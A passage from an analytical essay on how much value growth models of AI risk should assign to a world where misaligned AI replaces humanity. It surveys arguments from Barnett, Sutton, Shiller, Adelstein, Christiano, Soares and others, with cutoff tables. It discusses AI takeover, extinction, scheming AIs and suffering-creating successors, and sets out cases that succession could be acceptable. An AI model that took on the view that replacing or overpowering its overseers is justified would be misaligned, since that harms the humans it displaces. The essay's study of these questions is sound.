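Growiec and Prettner model a danger that grows with consumption, and they point out that discounting reduces the weight of both the future risk and the future benefits of growth. In some of their settings, the future without AI has infinite value, so the planner refuses the AI however slowly the danger grows. Assigning any finite value to the successor world would not change that decision.

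Low discounting also changes how much r matters. These cutoffs put a successor ratio into Jones's formula for a singularity without longer lives, at γ = 2:

| Effective discount rate | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | Any risk accepted from r of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 14% | 71% | 100% | 0.929 |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 6.2% | 31% | 100% | 0.969 |
| 0.1% | 0.68% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 68% | 0.993 |
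| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.71% | 7.1% | 0.9993 |

For a very patient planner, the acceptable risk rises sharply as r nears 1, the point at which the successor world is as good as the human future it replaces. At a discount rate of 0.01%, the planner would accept less than a 1% risk of extinction if the successor world were nine tenths as good as the aligned-AI world, but would accept certain extinction if the two were equally good.

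### How long each civilization lasts

The successor ratio compares whole futures, so it depends on how long they last as well as how good each year is. Because a yearly risk of extinction acts like extra discounting, a civilization that produces F welfare a year and faces a yearly extinction risk h is worth F/(ρ + h). Using A for the aligned-AI world and S for the successor world,

r = (F_S/F_A) × (ρ + h_A)/(ρ + h_S).

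Suppose the two worlds are equally good each year, and the human-led one lasts 1,000 years on average, which means a yearly risk of 0.1%. The successor ratio is then:

| Discount rate ρ | Successor lasts 100 years on average | Successor lasts 10,000 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

At a 2% discount rate, it makes little difference whether the machines last 1,000 years or 10,000. Without discounting, r equals the ratio of the machine and human civilizations' lifespans. A patient planner's decision could therefore depend on whether machines or humans are better at avoiding later disasters, even if everyone agrees about how good their lives would be.

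Population growth has the opposite effect to extinction risk. If the successor population grows at rate n, its value becomes F_S/(ρ + h_S − n), which is infinite once n reaches ρ + h_S. But exponential growth can't go on forever. A reader of the original post of *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* expects the economy eventually to slow to growing in proportion to the cube of time, as civilization spreads outwards at close to the speed of light, and then to stop growing. If population follows the same path, its total value is finite at any positive discount rate. At a zero discount rate, the planner has to estimate how much of the universe each civilization would reach and how long it could keep its minds running there.

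## Grounds for a positive value

Nobody can measure the successor ratio r, so anyone who gives the successor world a positive value has to argue for it. The arguments start from quite different premises, and the ratios they support range from barely above zero to more than 100. Several of the arguments describe a successor that people would choose, whereas the growth models require as an input the value of one that nobody meant to create.

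### The asteroid and the takeover

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a utilitarian case for a positive r in essays published in 2024 and 2025. He argues that a giant asteroid would end human life and any civilization that might have followed, but AI systems that killed or displaced us could build a civilization across many galaxies. The usual longtermist argument for delay rests on the loss of all future generations, so it applies to the asteroid but not to an AI takeover.

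The comparison alone shows only that r doesn't have to be zero. To argue that r is near 1, Barnett adds that utilitarians count welfare, or satisfied preferences, no matter who has them. They would therefore need a reason to expect less of either under AI rule to justify a much lower r, and Barnett doesn't find one. This argument assumes that AIs can have welfare, which is a separate dispute. AIs that learn from human data would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable, even if they didn't adopt human preferences. Even an AI with a silly goal might enjoy reaching it, much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch.

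Few people share the utilitarian goal of filling the universe with happy beings. People do deliberately breed conscious animals in large numbers, but mostly for food. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend their new wealth mainly on themselves and their families. The result could be a small, rich population, whereas AIs would have had a huge, poorer one.

On Jones's scale that difference could be very large. If 10 billion humans each consume 100 times what an average American does today, each has a welfare of 6.99 a year at γ = 2. If a trillion AIs share the same resources instead, each consumes as much as today's average American and has a welfare of 6, provided Jones's utility function applies to machines. The AIs' total welfare is then about 86 times the humans' total. This r of 86 assumes that surviving humans would create no digital minds of their own.

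Barnett concludes, more modestly, that the value of aligning AI is very uncertain on utilitarian grounds and plausibly close to neutral. The argument against delay needs that value to be close to neutral, because a fairly good successor isn't enough. If civilization would last a billion years, equally good throughout, and the planner doesn't discount, then lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years at r = 0, a million years at r = 0.9, and only ten years at r = 0.999999. A longtermist can therefore agree with Barnett that most of the future's value would survive a takeover and still want a long delay.

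### Value created on purpose

Barnett's 2024 essay focused on consumption, where humans and AIs both satisfy their own wants and the resulting welfare might be similar. Critics replied that they expect most value to come instead from agents who deliberately try to create it. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could contain far more welfare than one that happens to feel content while managing a chip factory.

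We can put this into a formula much like the earlier one for super-beneficiaries. Let a unit of resources produce 1 unit of welfare as a by-product of economic activity, and k units when someone uses it to create welfare on purpose. If the aligned-AI world devotes a share s of its resources to this and the successor world a share q,

r = (1 − q + q·k) / (1 − s + s·k).

With s = 10% and q = 1%, r is 1 when deliberate effort makes no difference (k = 1), 0.57 at k = 10 and 0.11 at k = 1,000. If s and q are swapped, r is about 9 at k = 1,000. The critics' point about deliberate effort therefore favours whichever side would try harder, which isn't necessarily humans.

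Critics have reasons to think humans would use resources altruistically. Rich people already give away large fortunes, or pledge to. Some people think carefully about what is good and would change their plans accordingly, and they might control most of the computing power even if they are a minority. If nine people in ten mainly want status, they may compete for things like land on Earth or the best-looking stars, and sell their computing power cheaply to the tenth person. That would raise s in the formula well above the share of people who are altruists.

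Barnett answers that selfish happiness counts too. If an AI gives itself an intensely good experience, a utilitarian should value that experience as much as one the AI gives someone else. The critics doubt that current training makes AIs want good experiences for themselves. They think AIs are more likely to want particular things to happen in the world. They also point out that selfish beings have little reason to create many others.

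Two groups that both want to create good experiences might disagree about which ones are best. One critic thought that a world designed by someone else could easily contain 100 times less value per unit of computing power, by the critic's standards. If both worlds devote 10% of their resources to creating welfare, but k is 1,000 for humans and 10 for the AIs, r is about 0.02.

### How much AIs would share our values

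Another reply is that we know something about human values and much less about those of an unaligned AI. A critic illustrated this with a toy model in which there are a million possible values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. An aligned AI gives each human value equal weight, so yours gets one part in 1,000. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the million, so yours gets an average weight of one part in a million, however many it draws. If you care only about that one value, r is 0.001.

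The result depends on the AI drawing its values at random, and Barnett denies that it would, because people will train the AI on human data. If each of its values has a 50% chance of coming from the human set and is otherwise random, the average weight on your value is just over one part in 2,000, and r rises to 0.5. In this model r is roughly the share of the AI's values that come from humans, so the disagreement is about how large a share training would produce.

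Barnett also asks why the critics don't worry as much about their grandchildren as about AIs. Every generation leaves the world to people with somewhat different values, and hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The critics accept that human values drift, but expect future humans to share far more of our background than AIs will. Pleasure, pain and empathy probably help explain why some humans became utilitarians, and an AI might lack one or more of these. Barnett suggests that AIs might also lack some of our anti-utilitarian intuitions, such as the wish to leave wild habitats alone, but a critic replied that they could just as easily lack the utilitarian ones.

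It seems to me fair to say that neither side has much evidence here, so r could be well below 1 without being negligible.

### What ignorance implies

Barnett's fallback argument is that an AI civilization could be far more valuable than ours or far less, and we don't know which, so we should suspend judgment and not assume it is worse. Critics objected that calling that assumption speciesist shifts the burden of proof. They said that equal value is a strong claim and also needs evidence.

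A planner can't suspend judgment, though, because the planner has to put a number for r into the cutoff formula. Symmetric ignorance doesn't establish r = 1 or any other number, because the average depends on which value the planner chooses as the center. Two planners could both say they have no idea whether the successor world is good and still reach different cutoffs. If one of them treats r as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, its average is 1 and that planner accepts any risk. If the other uses a range from −1 to 1, the average is 0, which gives Jones's original cutoff.

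When we are uncertain how much an AI civilization is worth relative to ours, the choice of unit can determine which looks better on average. Suppose the AI civilization is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as ours or a tenth as much. It is worth 5.05 on average if our civilization is the unit, but ours is also worth 5.05 on average if theirs is the unit. This is an instance of the two-envelope problem. The growth models measure everything in units of human life, so they would favour the AIs only because of that choice of unit.

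So symmetric ignorance justifies a wide spread of values for r, and the average of that spread could be almost anything. A planner who thinks valuable civilizations are hard to produce might assign a 90% chance to r = 0. r would then have to average 10 across the remaining 10% of the probability for the overall average to reach 1.

### The people alive now

Barnett calls human extinction a devastating tragedy, because it would kill eight billion people, and doesn't want AIs to replace anyone by force. But Barnett claims that extinction would not destroy all the value in the universe's future.

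Barnett has a separate argument against delay that, like Bostrom's timing model, counts only people who already exist. The argument is that a pause would delay AI cures for ageing and disease, and people would die before the cures arrived. Suppose a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year, or 680 million in total, which is 8.3% of the world's population. The pause would spare everyone a 1% chance of death, but if AI could have saved all 680 million, 8.3% of the population would die because of it.

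A pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. One critic agreed that, if future lives count for nothing, a pause that lowers risk more slowly than roughly this is not worthwhile, but expected a real pause to lower it faster. A pause would also harm some people less than others, since a 25-year-old has little chance of dying from natural causes during a ten-year pause. If AI could save only half of those who would otherwise die, the break-even rate is about 0.4 points a year.

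Barnett cites Jones's finding that a one-in-three chance of extinction might be worth taking. That figure assumes log utility. Jones's planner is far more cautious at γ = 2, though less so if AI also lengthens lives, the benefit Barnett emphasizes.

This argument doesn't support a positive value for r, because someone who counts only the people alive today assigns no value to the successor world. How much risk they would accept depends entirely on how much those people gain from AI. The argument is also hard to combine with the utilitarian one, since a planner who counts future humans as well as future AIs loses much less by waiting.

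### Descendants and better replacements

*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) says that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", not an alien species competing with us. The essay uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, which includes much more than DNA. It argues that natural selection favours instincts to help even very strange descendants, so an instinct to fight them would be an evolutionary mistake.

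Natural selection has also favoured many things that most people consider bad, so an outcome isn't good just because natural selection favours it. If the argument works, it gives us a reason to count AI welfare as we would count our children's. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, that would mean a high value for λ, the weight on the AI civilization's utility. The argument doesn't establish how much welfare there would be, so it doesn't determine r.

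Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* tests the same intuition with an opposing case, in which an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, and a clever trick might defeat it. The essay expects nearly everyone to side with the humans, and finds that some of this resistance remains even if the AIs that replace us are conscious individuals who love art and philosophy. One reply, following Quillette, would be that AIs aren't aliens. But the thought experiment also involves killing people, which is wrong and would lower the value of a violent succession even if the successors were as happy as we are.

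Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further and says that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it. He set out this view in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then gain resources and power over time.

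These steps support the claim that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Inevitability can still raise the risk cutoff a great deal, because it can make the no-AI world worse. Suppose the aligned-AI world is worth 342 and the successor world is worth −100. If refusing the AI only delays a similar successor world, the no-AI world might be worth −90. The cutoff is then 432/442, or 98%, even though r is negative, because refusing the AI is almost as bad as taking the risk and losing.

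Sutton also regards the arrival of designed intelligence as a major step in the history of the universe. Someone who values intelligence or complexity for its own sake may value a machine civilization highly even if nobody in it enjoys anything. The planner in the growth models values welfare, so this view doesn't support any particular r unless someone decides how many happy lives a given amount of complexity is worth.

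The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues from welfare that we have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if we can do so at a fairly small sacrifice to ourselves. We may eventually be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, including a capacity for better lives than ours. Shiller concludes that we should then arrange our own extinction so that these beings can use the planet's resources.

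Given those premises, r is above 1, by an amount that depends on what humans would otherwise do with the resources. Replacing people could gain a lot if they would otherwise have to compete with artificial beings for one crowded planet, but it gains almost nothing if people would keep a small part of a large universe, as Shulman and Bostrom propose. Shiller's argument also assumes that people carefully design the new beings to have good lives.

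### Christiano's good successor

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be morally valuable. He distinguished moral patients, whose suffering matters, from good successors, whose preferences we would be glad to see satisfied. A being can be a moral patient without being a good successor. Christiano thinks that being a good successor matters most for the long-run future, because a civilization's preferences determine what it builds.

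Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suspects that these people are picturing children, and says it would be just as accurate to picture a corporation. An automated PepsiCo, for example, could spread through the universe and maximize something like profit. Barnett replies that such an AI might still be conscious and enjoy its success. Christiano doubts that this would help much, because good experiences that nobody is trying to produce probably won't add up to a morally significant amount. On that view, an accidental successor has an r near zero even if it is conscious.

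*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with AI, discusses Christiano's thought experiment for finding a better successor. We simulate evolution until it produces a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then test whether its members are "nice" before giving them control of our world. The central test is whether they would do the same for a civilization they had simulated, rather than risk extinction. If civilizations generally followed this policy, the nice ones would sometimes inherit each other's worlds, so the policy might also be in their own interest.

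According to the commentary, niceness probably cannot be defined precisely, and the simulated history might contain a lot of suffering. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one critic thought that predicting an alien society's behavior might be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano agreed that creating such a civilization would be extremely difficult but expected the later steps to be easier, because we could rerun the simulation under many conditions.

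Christiano would rather build an aligned AI even if a good successor were available, because people could then take their time and hand over later if that still seemed right. He considers the good successor a plausible Plan B if alignment proves too hard. Someone who prefers a certain handover to a gamble with a 90% chance of the aligned-AI world and a 10% chance of an empty universe must put r at 0.9 or more.

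The option to hand over later also limits how far r can rise above 1. Suppose a good successor would be worth ten times a human-run future. If people with aligned AI would certainly discover this and hand over, the aligned-AI world is also worth about ten times a human-run future, and r is about 1. If the chance that they would do so is 50%, r is 1.8, and at 10% it is 5.3. Barnett is sceptical of the option's value because it is worth having only if humans would use it well.

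### AIs that reason about morality

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics and change their aims when they find better arguments. He thinks humans probably wouldn't make these decisions well, because almost every past society did things that now look monstrous and it would be surprising if ours were the exception. Such AIs could be wiser and kinder than people, and they could decide faster in a world that changes quickly.

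Adelstein compares three futures. In the best, the correct moral values guide how civilization uses its resources. In the second, a fair compromise between reasonable moral views guides it. In the third, no moral view guides it, much as today. Adelstein guesses that each future is worth less than a tenth of the one before, which would put the third below 1% of the best. Adelstein expects the third if humans stay in charge.

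Bentham's Bulldog (2026) concludes in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* that moral error reduces expected value more than extinction does.

These guesses would support an r above 100 if humans would never hand over to AIs and the AIs that replaced them were ideal moral reasoners. But Adelstein wants people to build such AIs deliberately and survive, perhaps keeping the solar system while the AIs manage the rest. That future is an aligned-AI world. If it is worth 1 and an accidental successor only reaches the unguided level of 0.01, r is 0.01. If there is only a 10% chance that surviving humans would hand over well, the aligned-AI world is worth about 0.11 on average and r is still only about 0.09. Assigning a higher value to reflective AIs therefore increases the estimated loss from an accident that prevents people from building them.

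Adelstein sets strict conditions for the handover. People would need strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, and the AIs would have to be good at philosophy, stable in their aims and willing to keep revising their values. They should also already have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Adelstein says that giving a misaligned AI control of the world would be "extremely bad".

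It isn't clear that anyone could check whether the philosophical condition is met. Adelstein proposes surveys of professional philosophers and special benchmarks, but Adelstein's follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, acknowledges that most philosophical answers can't be verified. One participant in *Dialogue*, a debate about whether goodness is a natural concept that different minds would discover, argues that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered such a concept. On this view, our moral ideas work tolerably well in situations close to everyday life but fail badly outside them, where a civilization of superintelligent machines would need them.

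A commenter on the essay at Forethought's site wouldn't trust moral reasoning from an AI that had never faced real pain or the possibility of extinction. Training could also produce AIs that repeat 21st-century moral opinions, a danger Adelstein raises too. Their successor world might then be no better than the unguided human one.

Moral theories also disagree about what the best future would be. A world that maximizes total welfare might contain vast numbers of lives that are only slightly good. Under a critical-level theory, which counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold, that world could be worse than an empty one. Two planners who agree on every fact about such a successor could therefore disagree about r, with one setting it at 100 and the other below zero.

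### Designed and accidental successors

Shiller's artificial beings, Adelstein's moral reasoners and the civilization that passes Christiano's test are all successors that people choose. In the growth models, by contrast, the successor world comes about when people try to build an AI that serves them and it kills them. Such an AI has already failed a basic test of niceness, and whatever led it to kill people may also affect how it treats other minds.

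Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AIs might on average be more moral than people, because human evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose training data that doesn't reward these traits and can monitor what the AIs do. A takeover suggests that these efforts failed, perhaps completely, but Forethought allows that they might have partly succeeded, so r needn't be zero.

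A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 90% of possible AIs are kind, with r = 1, and the rest are indifferent, with r = 0. Kind AIs cause human extinction 1% of the time, by mistake, and indifferent ones 50% of the time. The average r across all these AIs is 0.9. Only 15% of the AIs that cause extinction are kind, so the average r among them is 0.15. At γ = 2, using 0.9 would give a cutoff of 49%, while the correct figure of 0.15 gives 5.8%.

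Better safety work can lower the r that the models should use. If kind AIs never caused extinction by mistake, every extinction would be caused by an indifferent AI, and r would be zero no matter how many kind AIs people could have built.

A successor that people design and install on purpose is a separate option for the planner. Because it would not come about by accident, the planner can compare its value directly with that of the aligned-AI world and the no-AI world. The planner can also ask whether it requires anyone to die, since AIs that deserve to inherit the universe could presumably let humans go on living in it.

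## Grounds for a zero or negative value

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists misaligned AI takeover and human extinction among the "roughly zero-value futures" that people commonly try to prevent. People who assign zero value to the world after a takeover may think that the machines will feel nothing, that their goals will be worthless, or that their welfare doesn't count. Someone can reject one of these claims and still hold the others.

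### Machines that feel nothing

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) imagines an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows, which satisfy some abstract drives it picked up in training. The puppets never repeat a line, but no one is watching. The AI never had feelings, and long ago it had unfeeling machines take it apart, because staying around to watch wasn't the most efficient way to get more shows.

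Soares would call it "a win" if the future were full of strange artificial minds enjoying themselves in ways we could hardly understand, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

If Soares is right that the machines would have no feelings, r is zero rather than negative, because they couldn't suffer. But a planner who is unsure has to allow for the chance that they would have feelings. If that chance is 20%, and a successor world of machines with feelings would be nine tenths as good as the aligned-AI world, then r averages 0.18, and the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 5.9%.

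An unfeeling AI could also rule over minds that do feel. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) points out that we don't know what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that doesn't care about suffering is more likely to create large numbers of them by accident.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that some digital minds might have moral status on grounds other than feeling, such as sapience. To get a positive r from this, the planner would need a theory on which a life without any experience can still go well, for instance because the mind achieves what it wants.

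### Goals without worth

Machines might instead have feelings but spend the universe's resources on something pointless, such as the paperclips in Growiec and Prettner's first failure mode. Soares warns against assuming that conscious beings will care about each other. In another of the post's stories, humans meet alien drones whose queen wants to kill the humans for their resources. When the humans ask whether sentient beings naturally respect each other, the drones reply, "that's a you thing". Wanting strangers to flourish is generous, but it is still a human value, and an AI won't have it unless someone works out how to put it there.

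This supports a low r, but it supports an r of zero only on some views of what makes a life go well. As Barnett argues, a conscious machine with a silly goal, such as making paperclips, can still have a good life if welfare consists of pleasure or satisfied desires. Its life is close to worthless only if welfare requires something more, such as friendship, knowledge or worthwhile achievements. If welfare doesn't require more, the planner needs Soares's other prediction, that there will be almost no conscious beings, to justify a value near zero.

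In the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano objects that stories like these don't address the views of people such as Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, who are relaxed about succession. In his rough summary, they think humans and AIs will probably want different things, and humans would prefer to get their way. But on this view, humans shouldn't make enormous sacrifices for that or keep AIs in permanent servitude, because they wouldn't want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. The paperclip example makes this view look foolish only because it assumes a sterile result that real AIs are unlikely to produce.

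Christiano doesn't welcome a takeover, and puts the chance that one would kill billions of people at about 50%. Christiano and Soares disagree partly about whether AIs would care slightly about weaker beings, as people do. This disagreement has limited bearing on r, because an AI with a trace of such kindness might well leave some humans alive, and then the result isn't a successor world.

### Welfare that the planner doesn't count

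Growiec and Prettner's planner counts only human welfare, so r would be zero even if machines had wonderful lives. The obvious objection is that this is speciesism, giving a being's welfare less weight merely because of its species. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, criticizes plans for a superintelligence that would do only what humans want, and argues that other sentient beings should count too. Shulman and Bostrom add that many of our moral intuitions rely on facts about human nature that may not hold for digital minds.

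One reply is that partiality isn't always prejudice. Few people think parents are wrong to put their own children first, so perhaps humans may put humanity first. But good parents still give other children's welfare some weight, so this kind of partiality justifies a discount rather than a zero. If each unit of machine welfare counts a tenth as much as a unit of human welfare, an r of 0.9 becomes 0.09, and the cutoff is 5.4%. If there are very many machines, a discount may not be enough to make the planner refuse a risk. With an undiscounted r of 100, the planner refuses a 10% risk only if the weight on machine welfare is below about half a percent.

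A planner who counts only human welfare must also assign zero to a world of tortured machines. That seems much harder to defend than indifference to happy ones. We usually let people favour their families when they hand out benefits, but we don't let them hurt strangers for a small family gain. A planner who reasons this way would discount the machines' happiness but count their suffering in full.

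The planner might instead count only people who already exist. Jan Narveson, a philosopher whose view Émile Torres (2025) describes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sees nothing bad in everyone freely choosing not to have children, even if humanity ends as a result. Machines that don't exist yet then add nothing to the total, and neither do future humans. (An AI that already exists and has welfare when the planner decides would still count.)

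Bostrom's timing results for existing people show that this zero value doesn't imply caution. In Jones's model, if births and deaths are both 1% a year, ignoring future births raises the cutoff for acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 4.9% to about 5.5%.

This view is hard to make consistent. Suppose that adding a happy person to the world is exactly as good as adding nobody, and that the same is true of adding that person with an even happier life. The two additions must then be equally good, although the second is plainly better. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how difficult it is to find an acceptable theory that captures this kind of neutrality.

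The view also makes it neutral to create a mind in agony. Some philosophers avoid this with the Asymmetry, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes. On this principle, creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating a happy one is at best neutral. The successor world then can't be worth more than zero, however many happy minds it contains, and even a small miserable minority makes its value negative.

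### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres asks whether it would be so bad if a superintelligence killed everyone, and first distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but people disagree about whether anything else about extinction is bad.

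On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths that lead to it. On further-loss views, the state of Being Extinct is also bad, because humanity loses everything it would otherwise have gone on to have. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist. Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that grows worse with every death. When the last person dies, the badness levels off on equivalence views, jumps on further-loss views and drops on pro-extinctionist views.

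Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view but still considers the murder of eight billion people almost unimaginably terrible. Jones's planner, who counts people not yet born, takes a further-loss view. With births and deaths at 1% a year and γ = 2, the welfare of future people makes up about a third of the loss from extinction in Jones's yes-or-no model. The share would be higher for a more patient planner.

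For most of the paper, Torres assumes that the superintelligence has no moral value. If it does have value, whether "human extinction" has happened depends on how "human" is defined. Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres remarks that under such a definition, killing every *Homo sapiens* would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. So two people could agree that human extinction must not happen and still disagree about whether to let machines replace us.

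Successors could make up for some of the further losses that Torres lists, but not others. They could finish a scientific theory of the universe and remember us. They could replace the universe's only known moral agents if they are moral agents themselves. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler also mentions graceful dancing, intimate friendship and warm family celebrations, and it isn't clear that a machine version would preserve what people value in these. A planner who cares about such things would have to give the successor world a lower r than its total welfare suggests.

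### Killing as an extra loss

If killing people is wrong beyond the welfare they lose, or causes harm that the growth models leave out, we can subtract an extra loss L from V_S. The cutoff becomes

δ* = (V_A − V_0) / (V_A − V_S + L),

or, when V_A is positive, δ_0/(1 − r + L/V_A).

Torres gives reasons to think L could be large. People who know the world is ending may feel a despair that no ordinary disaster causes, because they can't console each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. L also depends on how humanity ends. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity died out, distinguishes a killing-extinction from a dying-extinction and accepts only the second. In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. If the persuasion is honest, L might be close to zero.

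L has to equal V_S to bring a positive successor value back to zero. The table shows new calculations for γ = 2, where V_A is about 342.

| Successor ratio r | Cutoff with L = 0 | L = 171 | L = 342 | L that cancels V_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 171 |
| 0.9 | 49% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 308 |
| 1 | any risk | 9.8% | 4.9% | 342 |
| 2 | any risk | any risk | any risk | 683 |

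In the no-AI world, again with births and deaths at 1%, the rest of an existing person's life is worth about 213. Suppose that killing someone is as bad, apart from the welfare they lose, as the loss of that welfare, so that L = 213. A successor world with r = 0.5 then has a negative value, and the cutoff is 4.3%. With r = 0.9, the value stays positive and the cutoff is 6.7%. But if a vast machine population gives an r of 100, L would have to be about 160 times the value of each victim's remaining life to bring the successor world's value down to zero.

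Some people will object to assigning any number, because they think killing everyone is forbidden whatever the benefits. Setting L to infinity represents this view, but then the planner must refuse any AI with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction. The same rule would forbid many other technologies.

Exposing people to the risk without their consent may also wrong them, even if no harm results. That wrong lowers the value of both outcomes of building the AI. At γ = 2, a well-behaved AI adds only 17, or less than three years of average American life per person. If the wrong subtracts more than 17 and the successor world is worth no more than the aligned-AI world, then building the AI isn't justified at any level of risk.

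### How a successor world could be worse than nothing

Sotala and Gloor use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. They describe several ways a superintelligence could cause such suffering without wanting to be cruel.

The AI might need workers, such as robots or software agents. Pain guides behaviour in many animals, so it may be a simple way to get useful behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid it. Joy might be less useful. One psychological hypothesis is that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage play, which builds skills and friendships. An AI that supplies everything its workers need might not want them to build up anything of their own. It could then fill the world with minds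 that feel pain but very little pleasure. Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this would require happiness and productivity to coincide.

The AI might also simulate minds. It could run copies of people to study human psychology, or replay the evolution of life to estimate how common alien civilizations are. If the simulations are detailed enough, the simulated beings may suffer as real ones do. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, notes that whoever runs the simulations might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save effort.

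Finally, AIs with different goals might fight, threatening to create suffering to extort concessions and sometimes carrying out the threat, even though none of them has suffering as a goal. Near misses are a related danger. Most goals have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI trained to reduce suffering could end up increasing it because of a single error. OpenAI once made a harmless mistake of this kind when a bug led it to train a language model to produce the outputs that people rated worst. Safety work that nearly succeeds could therefore lower r.

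There are good reasons to doubt that the successor world would be this bad. Even Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, and few agents have any reason to want suffering. Carl Shulman argues that if civilizations spend some of their resources on producing pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible, even a slight preference for pleasure could make happiness outweigh suffering overall. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), the future as a whole can also be expected to contain more happiness than suffering, but most of that happiness is in a few unlikely and extremely good futures. Somebody in those futures is presumably trying to create happiness, so this gives little reason to expect more happiness than suffering from an accidental successor.

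None of these writers proposes a value for r. To see how their scenarios could change the 4.9% cutoff, we can use Sotala and Gloor's simplified scale, on which a mostly happy life is worth +1 and a mostly unhappy one −1. We assume that every life in the aligned-AI world is happy. The assumptions in the table are only illustrative.

| Successor world | r | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| As many AI workers as there would have been people, 60% of them unhappy | −0.2 | 4.1% |
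| Unfeeling machines that simulate as many unhappy minds as there would have been people | −1 | 2.4% |
| A 1% chance of a conflict that makes it 1,000 times as bad as the aligned-AI world is good, and otherwise worth nothing | −10 | 0.44% |

### Giving suffering extra weight

So far one unhappy life has cancelled one happy life. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* calls the amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering a person's normative exchange rate. If the rate is k and a share s of the successors is unhappy, then for a machine population as large as the human one would have been,

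r = (1 − s) − k·s.

If one machine in ten is unhappy, k = 1 gives an r of 0.8 and a cutoff of 24%, k = 10 gives an r of −0.1 and a cutoff of 4.4%, and k = 100 gives an r of −9.1 and a cutoff of 0.48%. Two planners who agree on every fact about the machines' lives could therefore accept risks that differ by a factor of 50 if one uses k = 1 and the other uses k = 100.

*Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding 2020) defends views of this kind at book length. Some of them reject any exchange rate between happiness and suffering. On one, happiness is just the absence of suffering, so a perfectly untroubled mind gains nothing from extra pleasure and no world can be worth more than zero. On another, no amount of happiness can make up for torture-level suffering, so no finite r can represent the view. The planner would then minimize the expected amount of extreme suffering, and economic growth would hardly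 matter.

However, the planner has to apply the same weights to human lives. If 1% of the lives in the aligned-AI world are unhappy, that world is worth 0.89 per person at k = 10. At k = 100 it is worth slightly less than zero, and the 4.9% cutoff no longer applies.

### When human futures are negative too

People might also create suffering minds on purpose or through neglect. Humans killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI aligned with our current values could make our moral failings permanent. Brian Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, leaves open whether human-controlled AI would cause more or less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

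Suppose the planner thinks that the no-AI world is worth −10, the aligned-AI world −5 and the successor world 0, perhaps because its machines feel nothing. A well-behaved AI still brings a gain of V_A − V_0 = 5. But a catastrophe now brings a gain too, because V_A − V_S is −5. The rule for accepting the risk is

−5·δ ≤ 5,

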